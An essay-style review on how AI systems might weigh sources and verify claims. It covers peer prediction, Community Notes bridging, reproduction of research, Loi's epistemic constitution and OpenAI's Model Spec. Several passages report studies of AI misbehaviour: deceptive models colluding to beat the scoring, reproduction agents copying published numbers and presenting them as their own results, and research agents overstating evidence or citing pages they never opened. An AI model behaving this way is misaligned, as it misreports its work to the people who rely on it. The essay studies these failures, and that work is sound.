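Chen and colleagues compare two judges by counting how often each pair of verdicts occurs and taking the determinant of the resulting table. If the judges agree that four answers are correct and four are wrong, the determinant is 16. If one judge says "correct" every time, it is zero whatever the other judge says. The researchers calculate this for two separate batches of answers and multiply the results to get the reward. They then adjust each judge towards behaviour that earns a higher reward.

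On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the accuracy of the judges' majority verdict rose from 50.8% to 70.7% without any correct answers to learn from. The best single judge had started at 62.7%, so finding the strongest model would not explain the whole gain. On a set of harder school science questions, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 87.0%.

But a judge that reversed every verdict would earn the same payment, because the sign would change in both batches. Truth discovery has the same flip symmetry. Chen and colleagues assume that the judges start out fairly truthful and keep them close to where they started.

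Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a different score. To mark model A's answer, they measure how much it helps a third model predict model B's answer:

score = ln P(B's answer, given A's) − ln P(B's answer)

An answer that carries no information leaves the prediction unchanged and scores zero. Qiu and colleagues proved that if all the models start with the same beliefs, no equilibrium has a higher expected payoff than honesty. They also proved that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when starting beliefs differ, if the group is large enough and its members' beliefs come from the same distribution.

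To test the score in training, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions was about sixty times smaller. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

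Small predictors often worked better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak model can't solve the problem itself, so an honest hint helps it a lot and a false one hurts it a lot. The correlation between the scores and whether individual answers were correct was 0.19 with a predictor of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion.

The subject mattered even more. The correlation between models' average scores and their accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is a serious weakness if the method is used to rate news sources, because much of what news sources report is closer to general knowledge than to mathematics.

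### Collusion and yes-men

The proofs about honesty cover a participant who lies alone, not a group that lies together. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones when two or three of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, the honest models scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

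Miller and colleagues suggest randomly choosing the person each rater must predict, after all the reports are in, so that conspirators can't easily arrange to help each other. An organiser could also look for suspicious patterns and hire an outside expert to check them. That would work, but it relies on an independent judgement, which peer prediction was supposed to make unnecessary.

A rater can distort the results without conspiring with anyone. If an employee knows what the boss thinks, no payment for predicting the boss's opinion can get the employee to report only their own. The same would be true of a small newspaper that knows what the main news agency is about to report.

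### How bridging works in Community Notes

Bridging guards against one-sided agreement by giving most credit to claims that people who usually disagree both accept. Its best-known use is Community Notes on Elon Musk's social network X. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The algorithm, which *Birdwatch* (2022) describes under the programme's original name, predicts each rating as

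rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, iᵤ is how lenient rater *u* is, and iₙ is how helpful note *n* seems after allowing for the other terms. fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm finds the values that best fit the existing ratings, without anyone labeling raters as left or right, so people who rate notes alike end up close together on the scale.

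X shows a note publicly if iₙ is at least 0.40 and marks it as unhelpful if iₙ is −0.08 or less. Notes in between need more ratings. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), when the algorithm fits the ratings, it penalises large values of iᵤ and iₙ five times as heavily as large values of fᵤ and fₙ. It therefore attributes a note's popularity mainly to viewpoint whenever viewpoint could explain it.

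Suppose that "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, that μ is 0.5, and that all raters are equally lenient. One camp sits at +1 on the viewpoint scale and the other at −1. Three notes would then get roughly these scores:

| Ratings | iₙ | fₙ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps say "helpful" | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| First camp says "helpful", second says "not helpful" | 0 | 0.50 | No |
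| First camp says "helpful", second doesn't rate it | 0.08 | 0.42 | No |

In the third case, even a million more ratings from the first camp wouldn't get the note displayed, because the algorithm would still attribute five-sixths of the note's extra popularity to viewpoint.

The viewpoint scale has only one dimension. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X chose this to avoid reading too much into limited data and expects to add dimensions later. Until then, the algorithm may miss divisions that don't match its main one. But the method doesn't depend on American politics. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that used the method to look for statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could support.

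### Accuracy, speed and coverage

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true. Even so, *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites several studies in which crowds checked facts about as accurately as experts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts whose truth other users had questioned and found that, in all ten topics it covered, inaccurate posts had notes displayed on them more often than accurate ones did.

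Some of that accuracy comes from professional fact-checkers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that note writers often rely on them. The writers are therefore choosing which sources to trust, even though the algorithm doesn't specify any.

Speed is a bigger problem. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) looked at about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median wait was 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict on it, and 87.9% of notes never got enough ratings to reach a verdict. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) quotes a study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, which concluded that notes reduce sharing but often appear after a post has spread most widely.

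Notes also cover few posts. In *Fact-check?*, the share of queried posts with a displayed note ranged from 1.9% for sports to 5.1% for technology. Only about 11.5% of proposed notes are published, according to research that *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites, and the most active 10% of contributors write roughly 58% of them.

X now lets AI systems propose notes, while people still do all the rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with an 86% increase in the number of notes rated helpful, mostly on posts for which no person had proposed one. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test in which raters accepted 13.1% of its AI-written notes as helpful and rejected 1.1% as unhelpful, compared with 18.0% and 4.1% of human notes. The AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which lowered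 their chances of being accepted as helpful.

Forethought suggests extending the idea to the whole internet. An AI would write notes and predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful, so that the notes could appear before real ratings came in. Forethought estimates that this would cost one to ten cents per tweet-length post. The predictions would need regular checks against readers' actual ratings, or the AI's opinion of what people agree on would gradually replace their agreement.

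### Truths that one camp will not accept

Bridging works worst on facts that one side rejects. In October 2026, NewsGuard looked at 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the US midterm elections. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that 176 had no note. NewsGuard chose which claims to include and sells a competing way of judging sources, but some of the examples are hard to dispute. One post said that New York and California had banned officials from asking voters for identification, though neither state has such a law.

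Better writing may not solve this. Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes an AI note writer built for the elections and reports that accuracy and neutral wording did not guarantee that raters would publish a correction. A group that wants to protect a false claim can block a note by rating it unhelpful, or perhaps by not rating it at all. X tries to detect groups of raters who act together, as *Gaming Consensus* (2026) notes, but people who sincerely believe the same falsehood can block a note without coordinating.

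Defenders can reply that a missing note isn't an endorsement of the post, and that a correction both sides accept will persuade people who would ignore a professional fact-checker. An AI can use this agreement as evidence without settling whether broad acceptance amounts to neutrality. If 12% of accurate notes and 2% of inaccurate ones win approval from both sides, then approval multiplies the odds that a note is accurate by 6, while failure to win approval multiplies them by only about 0.9. With numbers like these, an AI should give real weight to cross-party agreement and very little to its absence.

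## The case for checking claims instead of sources

An AI can find out whether New York bans officials from asking voters for identification by reading the state's election law, without knowing which political side accepts the answer. People who favour this approach regard trust in a source as a substitute for checking its claims. Readers rely on a newspaper's reputation because they have no time to check its stories, but a capable AI can look up documents, redo calculations and rerun a study's code. Once it has checked a claim, the source's reputation adds no further evidence, and the builders' opinion of the source can do no harm.

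Loi calls this the "Platonic" approach, after Karl Popper's criticism of political philosophies that assume privileged access to the truth. On this view, an argument is as good as its logic and evidence, and considering who made it is a bias.

Loi rejects checking claims instead of sources as a general policy, but accepts it wherever an AI can inspect the grounds for a claim directly, as with a mathematical proof or an experiment with transparent methods. An AI has to take a report of what happened inside a ministry on someone's word. Many cases are mixed, such as a rigorous argument whose premises come from other people. For these, Loi would have the AI check the logic without regard to the author, weigh the sources of the premises, and show users which parts it assessed each way.

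### A proof that stands whoever wrote it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anyone judging the claim by its source had reasons for doubt. Alpöge's employer made Claude and was about to sell shares to the public, and he admitted that he had not mastered all the mathematics.

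None of this mattered for long, because he had written the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, using several independent checking programs. Two of those programs have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the verifiers confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled, that the statement proved was the original hypothesis, and that the proof used no extra assumptions.

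Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Masullo's 900-page draft is in ordinary prose, and mathematicians were still working through it after Lean had checked Alpöge's 17 million lines.

Checking still requires some trust, since somebody has to rely on the checking programs and confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. But the programs apply the same checks whoever the author is, and anyone with enough computing power can run them again.

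The check also covers only what someone has written in Lean. Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the Lean version covers part of the paper. Two outside researchers noticed that the paper contains another important result, about the circuits needed to tell whether a list contains duplicates, which Lean had not fully checked. A reader who accepts the whole paper because of the Lean check is trusting its author for the unchecked parts.

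### Rerunning published research

Outside mathematics, the nearest equivalent is computational reproduction, running a study's own code on its own data to see whether it produces the published numbers. AI systems used to be bad at this. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) tested them on rating the reproducibility of 112 social science papers on a four-point scale. The best existing agent was right 21.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

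In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two newer agents the data and code from 54 papers, with the authors' names removed. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of 221 tasks right, and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. For OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. The test was easier in one way, because the researchers kept almost only results they could reproduce themselves. Working without the original code is harder. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that agents still struggled to reproduce whole tables and papers reliably from the authors' descriptions.

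Ten of the tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues set were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to report this. The agents' accuracy on those ten depended on what else they had seen:

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 100% | 100% |
| The published paper as well | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The paper, and instructions to look for analyses that matched it | 70.0% | 60.0% |

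When the agents could read the paper, they sometimes copied its numbers and presented them as their own results. They were relying on the study they were supposed to check. An AI that checks claims should therefore do as much of the work as possible before it sees the published answer.

A successful reproduction shows that the numbers follow from the data and the chosen analysis, but a different reasonable analysis might give a different answer. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had AI agents test this on ten management-journal studies. One agent listed the choices the researchers could have made, such as which cases to exclude. A second rejected the invalid ones before anyone saw a result, a third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviewed its work. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten papers, but in two of them, no valid analysis gave a statistically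 significant result in the same direction as the published finding. Five papers contained robustness claims that their own data did not support.

Repeating a study with new data is an even stronger test. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites large projects in which 36% of the tested results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics held up. An AI can rerun old code on its own, but it usually needs people to collect new data from human subjects.

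### Tracing a claim to its document

Many claims come from a document the speaker only half remembers. If a claim passes through five people and each has a 90% chance of repeating it correctly, it has only about a 59% chance of arriving intact. Checking the original document avoids the errors from all five retellings.

An annual competition called CheckThat! tests the first step, finding the document. Systems read social media posts that mention a scientific paper without linking to it, and search a fixed collection for the paper. They get 1 point for ranking it first, 1/2 for second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth. Schofield, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, averaged 0.58 and came 16th of 30 teams. The following year's winners, Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026*, averaged 0.76 on posts in English, German and French.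 The gap doesn't measure a year's progress, because the tests were different and only the second team was a winner. The 2026 collection also held only 10,000 papers and always included the right one, which makes the task much easier than searching the whole web.

AI systems are worse at the next step, reporting what the document supports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined the citations in reports by 14 models. The leading companies' models nearly always gave working links, and at least 80% of their citations were on the right topic. But the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

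Newer models still overstate their evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main conclusions of AI research reports with everything in the documents the reports cited. About a quarter of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence, as were about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and roughly nine in ten of Gemini Deep Research's. GPT Luna 5.6 had opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

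Automated checks on such reports make their own mistakes. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a program that looked up citations matched human judgements on only 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one missing from its databases.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with numbers in papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run, so checking only that a number appears somewhere would pass most of the errors. The researchers' stricter program also checked whether the context matched. It certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were sound, but these 85 were only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the others were sound too. An AI that treated every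 claim it failed to verify as false would therefore reject many true ones.

### The documents are testimony too

Every document that an AI uses to check a claim has an author. One automated procedure in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) accepts a claim if a web search finds at least one "credible" source that supports it, so the checker must still decide which sources are credible. Human fact-checkers face the same question because, as *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) explains, they find the publication behind a claim and then assess that publication's quality.

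Reproduction has this weakness as well. A data file contains what researchers say they measured, and invented data will reproduce perfectly.

Even official records can mislead a checker. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested AI judges on whether a cited document was still in force. Given a correct record from the publisher, the judges did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some replacements from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had by reading the texts alone. They usually didn't mention any conflict. When the researchers labeled the record unverified or possibly incomplete, three of the four judges largely went back to relying on the texts, but their false alarms also returned.

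Tracing a claim to its original record still helps, because the AI then has to trust only whoever made the record, not everyone who repeated the claim. But it must still decide whether to trust the record's maker.

### The price of a check

Checking a claim also takes more time and money than making one. *PaperRepro* (2026) mentions a project that needed 347 researchers to reproduce 110 social science papers. AI has made this far cheaper, and Gao and Xiao's much more demanding analysis took a few hours and tens of dollars per paper, but that is still far more than the few seconds it takes to invent a statistic.

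An AI therefore has to choose what to check, and sources' track records help it choose. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims from a source that is right 99% of the time and 1,000 from one that is right 60% of the time, and can check only 100. It will find about 20 errors if it picks claims at random from both sources, and about 40 if it picks only from the less accurate one.

The AI also has to judge how likely the 1,900 claims it hasn't checked are to be true. If it ignores the sources' names, it has to give every claim the same probability, about 80%, which is too low for one source and too high for the other. This is a simple example of Loi's point that ignoring sources is itself a policy on whom to trust.

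### Speaking against one's own interest

Loi's main example of the evidence this policy discards is a statement against the speaker's own interest, such as a tobacco executive's admission that smoking is dangerous. Suppose that if a new product is harmful, an executive would admit it 30% of the time, and if it isn't, the executive would still say it was 1% of the time. The admission multiplies the odds of harm by 30. A denial multiplies them by only about 0.7, because the executive would probably deny harm either way. A single accuracy score wouldn't reflect this difference.

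Loi adds three conditions. The speaker must really have made the statement, it must really hurt the speaker's interests in a way that gives a reason to trust it, and the listener must know enough about the situation to judge that harm. The first condition matters a great deal. If there is also a 5% chance that someone would fake the executive's admission, whether or not the product is harmful, the admission multiplies the odds by less than 6. Speakers can easily fake the second condition too. Loi cites Robert Cialdini, a psychologist who studies persuasion, who advises people to admit a weakness before presenting their strengths because it makes them seem honest.

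A defender of the Platonic approach could write a rule giving such statements extra credit. Loi replies that what a source risks by disagreeing with its own side varies too much between people and institutions to list in advance. Loi prefers a "Liberal" approach, in which the AI judges that risk case by case under norms that others can challenge.

The stronger Platonic reply is that judging sources matters only while their claims are hard to check. If an AI can analyse the safety data itself, it doesn't need to ask what the executive had to lose. AI should be able to check more claims as it improves, and the progress in reproducing research since 2025 supports this. The reply seems right for mathematics, and it is partly right for published research if the authors release honest data.

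The case for checking claims is much weaker for most news and history, because the AI didn't witness the events and the evidence may no longer exist. If two ministers disagree about what one of them promised in a private meeting, and nobody recorded it, even a more intelligent AI won't be able to find out what was said. It could compare their accounts with their later actions and consider what each has to gain, but then it would be judging the sources rather than checking the claim.

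## The case for published rules open to challenge

An AI weighing two ministers' conflicting accounts of a private meeting needs a rule for how much their past honesty and present interests should count. Any rule will have critics. A minister with a long record of accurate statements would want the AI to rely on track records, while a newly appointed rival would complain that this favours whoever has been in office longest.

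People who favour published rules want builders to write down the rules an AI uses to weigh sources, apply them to every source in the same way, and change them when the people affected make a good case. A newspaper that an AI distrusted could then find out which rule counted against it, check whether the AI had followed the rule, and argue for a better one. Supporters don't expect any rule to end arguments over how to weigh sources.

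Builders can combine this approach with the others. For example, they can publish a formula for scoring track records and let people criticise it.

### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

Loi has worked out a detailed version called a "Liberal" epistemic constitution, a written set of rules for how an AI forms and expresses beliefs. The name refers to the idea, unrelated to party politics, that a constitution can set fair procedures for people who disagree without deciding in advance who is right.

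The proposal draws on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that humans evolved reasoning mainly to persuade one another and judge one another's arguments. If so, people reason best when others challenge them, and good rules should protect people's ability to make those challenges.

To choose the rules, Loi adapts a test from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks whether someone subject to a principle could reasonably reject it. Loi asks whether people who want to keep inquiry "robust, cooperative, self-correcting" could reasonably reject a policy for forming beliefs.

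Scanlon's approach differs from choosing whichever policy has the best total effect. Suppose that discounting everything written in a certain dialect would slightly improve an AI's average accuracy, because many unreliable websites use it. A careful writer who uses the dialect could still object to losing credibility because of other people's mistakes. Under Scanlon's approach, that objection matters even if the gains to everyone else are larger.

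Loi derives eight principles from the test, mostly by asking who could object if the AI did the opposite:

| Principle | What the AI should do | Who could object if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show its reasons, evidence and judgements about sources | Anyone who might need to correct them |
| Costly signal crediting | Give extra weight to a statement that really cost the speaker something, if the cost is a reason to trust it | Speakers whose statements it would dismiss despite that cost |
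| Challenge-responsiveness | Answer objections with reasons | Anyone whose objection it would brush aside |
| Revisability | Change its policies for good reasons, but not because of pressure alone | Anyone with grounds for a change |
| Calibration | Express as much confidence as the evidence supports | People misled by overconfidence, or left without guidance by too much hedging |
| Provenance | Say whether a claim came from training, inference, the conversation or a search | Anyone trying to trace an error |
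| Representation fairness | Describe each side of a dispute accurately | People whose views it would distort |
| Gaming resistance | Give the same judgement however someone frames the question | People who aren't skilled at framing, and anyone who relies on the answer |

Crediting costly statements takes the most judgement, so Loi adds four "orientations", which describe what the AI should try to find out:

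- **Expected position.** What would this speaker normally say? The AI should answer from the speaker's commitments, record and public statements. If it relied on stereotypes, it could end up discounting groups that its training text misrepresents.
- **Costs of deviation.** What did the speaker risk by saying something else? It might be money, a job, friends or self-respect. The AI should ask this about every political side, though the answers will differ.
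- **Epistemic context.** Can the AI check the claim itself, or must it take someone's word? It should also judge separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and whether the source really said it.
- **Epistemic standing.** Who is in a position to know? An oncologist has better access than a nutritionist to the facts about chemotherapy. The AI should ask the same question about itself.

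### An argument about the debt brake

An exploratory test that Loi ran in the winter of 2025–26 shows what these rules would change. An AI auditor gave a model short policy arguments, repeating each one under different names, and asked it to rate each argument's strength from 0 to 1. One defended Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated the argument 0.65 both with no name attached and when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister from the pro-business FDP. It rated the argument 0.60 when it was attributed to Saskia Esken, co-chair of the centre-left SPD. The stated reason was that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual stance on public investment and social spending. In another conversation, the rating for an argument to reform the debt brake rose from 0.65 without a name to 0.75 with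 Lindner's. The stated reason was that if even he had changed his mind, the economic problems must be severe.

The model gave its ratings one after another within each conversation, so the order may have affected them. Even so, it counted an unexpected position against Esken's argument and in favour of Lindner's, and gave no rule that would explain the difference.

An AI that followed Loi's rules would take Esken's supposed argument in steps:

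1. It would assess the reasoning without considering her name. The text is the same, so this assessment would be too.
2. It would check whether she had really said it. If it found no speech or interview, it would warn the user about the name and leave its assessment of the reasoning alone.
3. If she had said it, the AI would compare the statement with her earlier ones and her party's, and ask what she had risked by making it.
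4. If the risk was real and gave a reason to trust her, the AI would become more confident in any premises it had to take on her word, and it would explain why.
5. It would show the user each of these judgements. If an SPD member produced evidence that Esken had always supported the debt brake, the AI would withdraw the extra credit. If the member merely insisted, it wouldn't.

In the test, the names were part of the experiment, so the AI would probably have stopped at step 2, with an unchanged rating and a warning.

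Loi accepts that two AIs could follow the same rules and still disagree, for instance about how much Esken had risked. A track-record formula avoids this problem because it gives the same result whoever runs it on the same data. Loi also hasn't yet turned the principles into standards that an auditor could apply, and leaves open whether current AI systems could follow them. An auditor can't simply look for ratings that change with the source's name, because the name is sometimes good evidence.

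### Human intermediaries

Loi's rules cover how a single AI reasons. Someone outside it must also be able to notice its mistakes, which is the main concern of *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper about AI and misinformation. It argues that computer scientists face a circular problem when they build an AI to detect misinformation. They can't know that the claims the AI flags are misinformation unless they know that its selection process is reliable, and they can't know that the process is reliable unless they know that the flagged claims are misinformation.

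According to the paper, deferring to expert consensus doesn't solve this, because somebody has to choose which consensus to use. A group that looks unanimous may have left out its dissenters, or some members may have signed a joint statement for practical reasons despite their doubts. The philosopher Peter Vickers has listed 30 scientific facts that he expects to last, such as that the Sun is a star, but getting all 30 right wouldn't show that an AI can handle a political dispute.

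Track records let an AI check some claims without first deciding whom to trust, since anyone can see whether it rained without trusting the forecaster's method. They help much less with claims that mislead people without being clearly false, such as the paper's example, "killer vaccine". The European Medicines Agency recorded about one reported death per 100,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and the vaccine didn't necessarily cause those deaths. The paper calls the phrase misleading because it implies a much stricter standard of safety than people use elsewhere. An AI can check the number of reported deaths against an answer key, but that doesn't settle which standard of safety is right.

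*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* would therefore rely on argument among many human intermediaries, such as newspapers, podcasts and campaign groups, which carry information from experts to the public. Experts can trust a vaccine trial because they understand its data and methods, but most citizens can't assess these and need someone who knows their concerns to question the experts for them. Different intermediaries do this for different groups and criticise one another's mistakes. Citizens compare what intermediaries tell them with what they conclude in discussion with each other, and revise both. An AI would be one more fallible participant, with no authority to settle the argument.

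The paper acknowledges that a dishonest intermediary can win trust using the same methods as an honest one, which it calls the symmetry problem. It concedes that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, but argues that pretending to have one would be worse because the supposed authority would be harder to correct. It also admits that open debate can fail, for example when a persuasive minority converts the majority to a falsehood.

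This argument is strongest against AI systems that remove or hide posts, the paper's main target. An AI asked about vaccines has to answer, and it needs some way to weigh the intermediaries when they contradict each other. The paper shows why the AI's weighting should be open to criticism, but offers little help in choosing it.

### Showing the weights

An AI is also an unusual participant if most people consult the same few models. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, warn that systems with overlapping training data and similar goals could lead everyone to gather and judge evidence in the same way. They propose making AI systems trustworthy, aligning them with people's goals in seeking knowledge, and building institutions and technical systems that can check them.

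To be trustworthy, an AI must be demonstrably competent, honest, humble and falsifiable, meaning others can examine its reasoning and show that it is wrong. On request, it should explain how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used, how it vetted its evidence and what would show the conclusion to be wrong. It should also say how much weight it gave each piece of conflicting evidence.

Marchal and colleagues compare this last requirement to Shapley values, which credit each contributor with the average difference it makes across every order in which the contributors could have joined. If the guru is right 80% of the time and a follower copies everything, whichever report the AI considers first multiplies the odds by 4, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over both orders on a logarithmic scale credits each report with multiplying the odds by 2, whereas two independent sources of the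 same quality would each be credited with 4. A user who saw these figures could tell that the second report had added nothing new.

They also suggest that AI systems could keep records of their exchanges with each other, including which sources each system used and how it weighted them. If two trustworthy systems disagreed, a third could examine the records and log its own reasoning. The public would help set standards, such as how many errors are acceptable in medicine or law, and could see a log of major model updates and retracted falsehoods.

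Parts of this framework would still require people to name good sources. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries", human-vetted collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that institutions such as libraries and universities maintain as a reference. Whoever chose the contents would have much the same influence as the people who pick TrustRank's starting pages.

A published explanation may also be false. Marchal and colleagues note that a model's account of its reasoning can be a rationalisation, and that methods for inspecting its internals may not scale to the largest models. Users may ignore a long explanation, or trust an answer more just because it comes with one. Outsiders can partly avoid these problems by testing the rule directly. If a builder says that an outlet's weight depends only on its accuracy, they can swap the names of two equally accurate outlets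 and check whether the answer stays the same.

### Letting users set the weights

Some users will dislike the weights even if they accept the rules. For them, Marchal and colleagues suggest combining a few fixed limits, such as refusing to create an immediate public health risk, with a good deal of user control. Within those limits, the AI would normally add context about society's interests and then let the user decide. For example, someone curious about the flat-Earth theory could explore it in depth but would also learn that scientists have debunked it.

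A builder could go further and let users set the source weights themselves, much as Forethought suggested for controversial fields.

How much harm these weights can do depends on whether they can change later. Suppose an AI combines 100 sources using Hedge, an algorithm that moves weight towards accurate sources, and a user gives a favourite source half the starting weight and divides the rest equally. However many questions follow, the AI's total Brier penalty can exceed the best source's by at most 10.6, compared with 9.2 if all the sources start with equal weight. But if the user fixes the favourite's share at half permanently, the harm has no such limit. Whenever the favourite was certain of a falsehood and every other source was certain of the truth, the AI would give the truth a probability of only 50%, even after the favourite had been wrong a thousand times.

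### What AI companies have published

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a core reason for having the document is that the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape".

The rules OpenAI published in October 2025, which it has since replaced, set out how models should treat sources (OpenAI, 2025). For factual questions, the model was to use "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On disputed topics, it was to describe the significant views fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and divide its attention according to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". It would normally take no side on moral questions such as euthanasia, but would say clearly that slavery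 and genocide are wrong. In another example, the model gave two students' identical proofs the same score, which agrees with Loi's rule for claims that an AI can check itself.

These instructions didn't explain how to recognise a reliable source. They also told the model to divide attention among views by both how widely they were accepted and how well the evidence supported them. These standards conflict when most people accept one view but the evidence favours another, and the wording left the model to decide how to balance them.

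OpenAI also let users and developers change the default. A company building its own product could tell the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the product's users might not know. In ChatGPT itself, however, OpenAI's rules did not allow outside customisation to add biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that objectivity remains one of the firmer defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear.

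*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a new example in which a user who once described themselves as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The good answer gives the views of supporters and critics, while the bad one has an undisclosed slant that a Democrat might like.

OpenAI has invited the public to comment on the new values and the trade-offs between them, but it still decides which comments to act on. Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

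thezvi contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models with the Spec's emphasis on rules of action. Good character may help a model in situations that no rule anticipated, but an outlet that felt unfairly treated would probably find it easier to show that the model had broken a specific rule than that it had lacked good character.

### Who counts as reasonable

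Critics can object that the word "reasonable" brings the designer's opinions back in. Loi's test considers only people who want inquiry to be cooperative and self-correcting, and somebody has to decide who qualifies. A builder could dismiss a complaint from Newsmax, or from Wikipedia's editors, by claiming that whoever complained doesn't care about the truth.

Loi could reply that this decision is open to challenge too, since the Liberal approach treats every claim about good evidence as open to dispute. The test also fairly clearly excludes some rules. People on either side of politics could reject a rule that penalised only their own side's changes of mind, and an outlet missing from NewsGuard AI's secret list could object that it has no way to find or correct a mistake.

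But the test leaves many choices open. The outlet in the earlier example, whose accuracy fell from 90% over 1,000 claims to 50% over the next 100, scores just under 65% if each new result reduces the weight of older ones by 1%, and about 74% if the reduction is 0.5%. Both rates seem reasonable, but a rival with a steady 70% would rank above the outlet only at the 1% rate. The builder still has to choose a rate, though publishing it at least lets the lower-ranked outlet see the reason for its rank.

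### Users who want to be flattered

Another worry is that users who set their own weights will pick sources that tell them what they want to hear. Loi draws on Mercier and Sperber's view that one-sided reasoning can be useful when opponents answer back, and argues that a flattering AI removes this check. Marchal and colleagues fear that personalised systems could keep people from encountering unfamiliar views.

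People already choose their own newspapers, though. An AI could at least show users the effect of their choice by giving the answer under their weights next to the answer under the default weights. Users could also tell the AI to always include the most accurate source that disagrees with them.

Users might not keep to that instruction. According to thezvi, the new Spec lets users cancel an earlier instruction meant to restrain them, but the model checks first if they don't make clear that they intend to. thezvi would like people to be able to bind themselves more firmly. That could help here, because users will be most tempted to drop the dissenting source when they dislike what it reports. It wouldn't help people who never wanted to hear from that source.

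### Rules that change too slowly

A public argument about rules may take months, and a false rumour can spread in hours. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* discusses the philosopher Ben Saunders's argument that governments may legitimately censor vaccine misinformation temporarily during a pandemic, when the conditions that normally help truth win a debate are missing. The paper answers that even well-meaning governments struggle to tell when this exception applies, and that they often spread confusing or false messages themselves.

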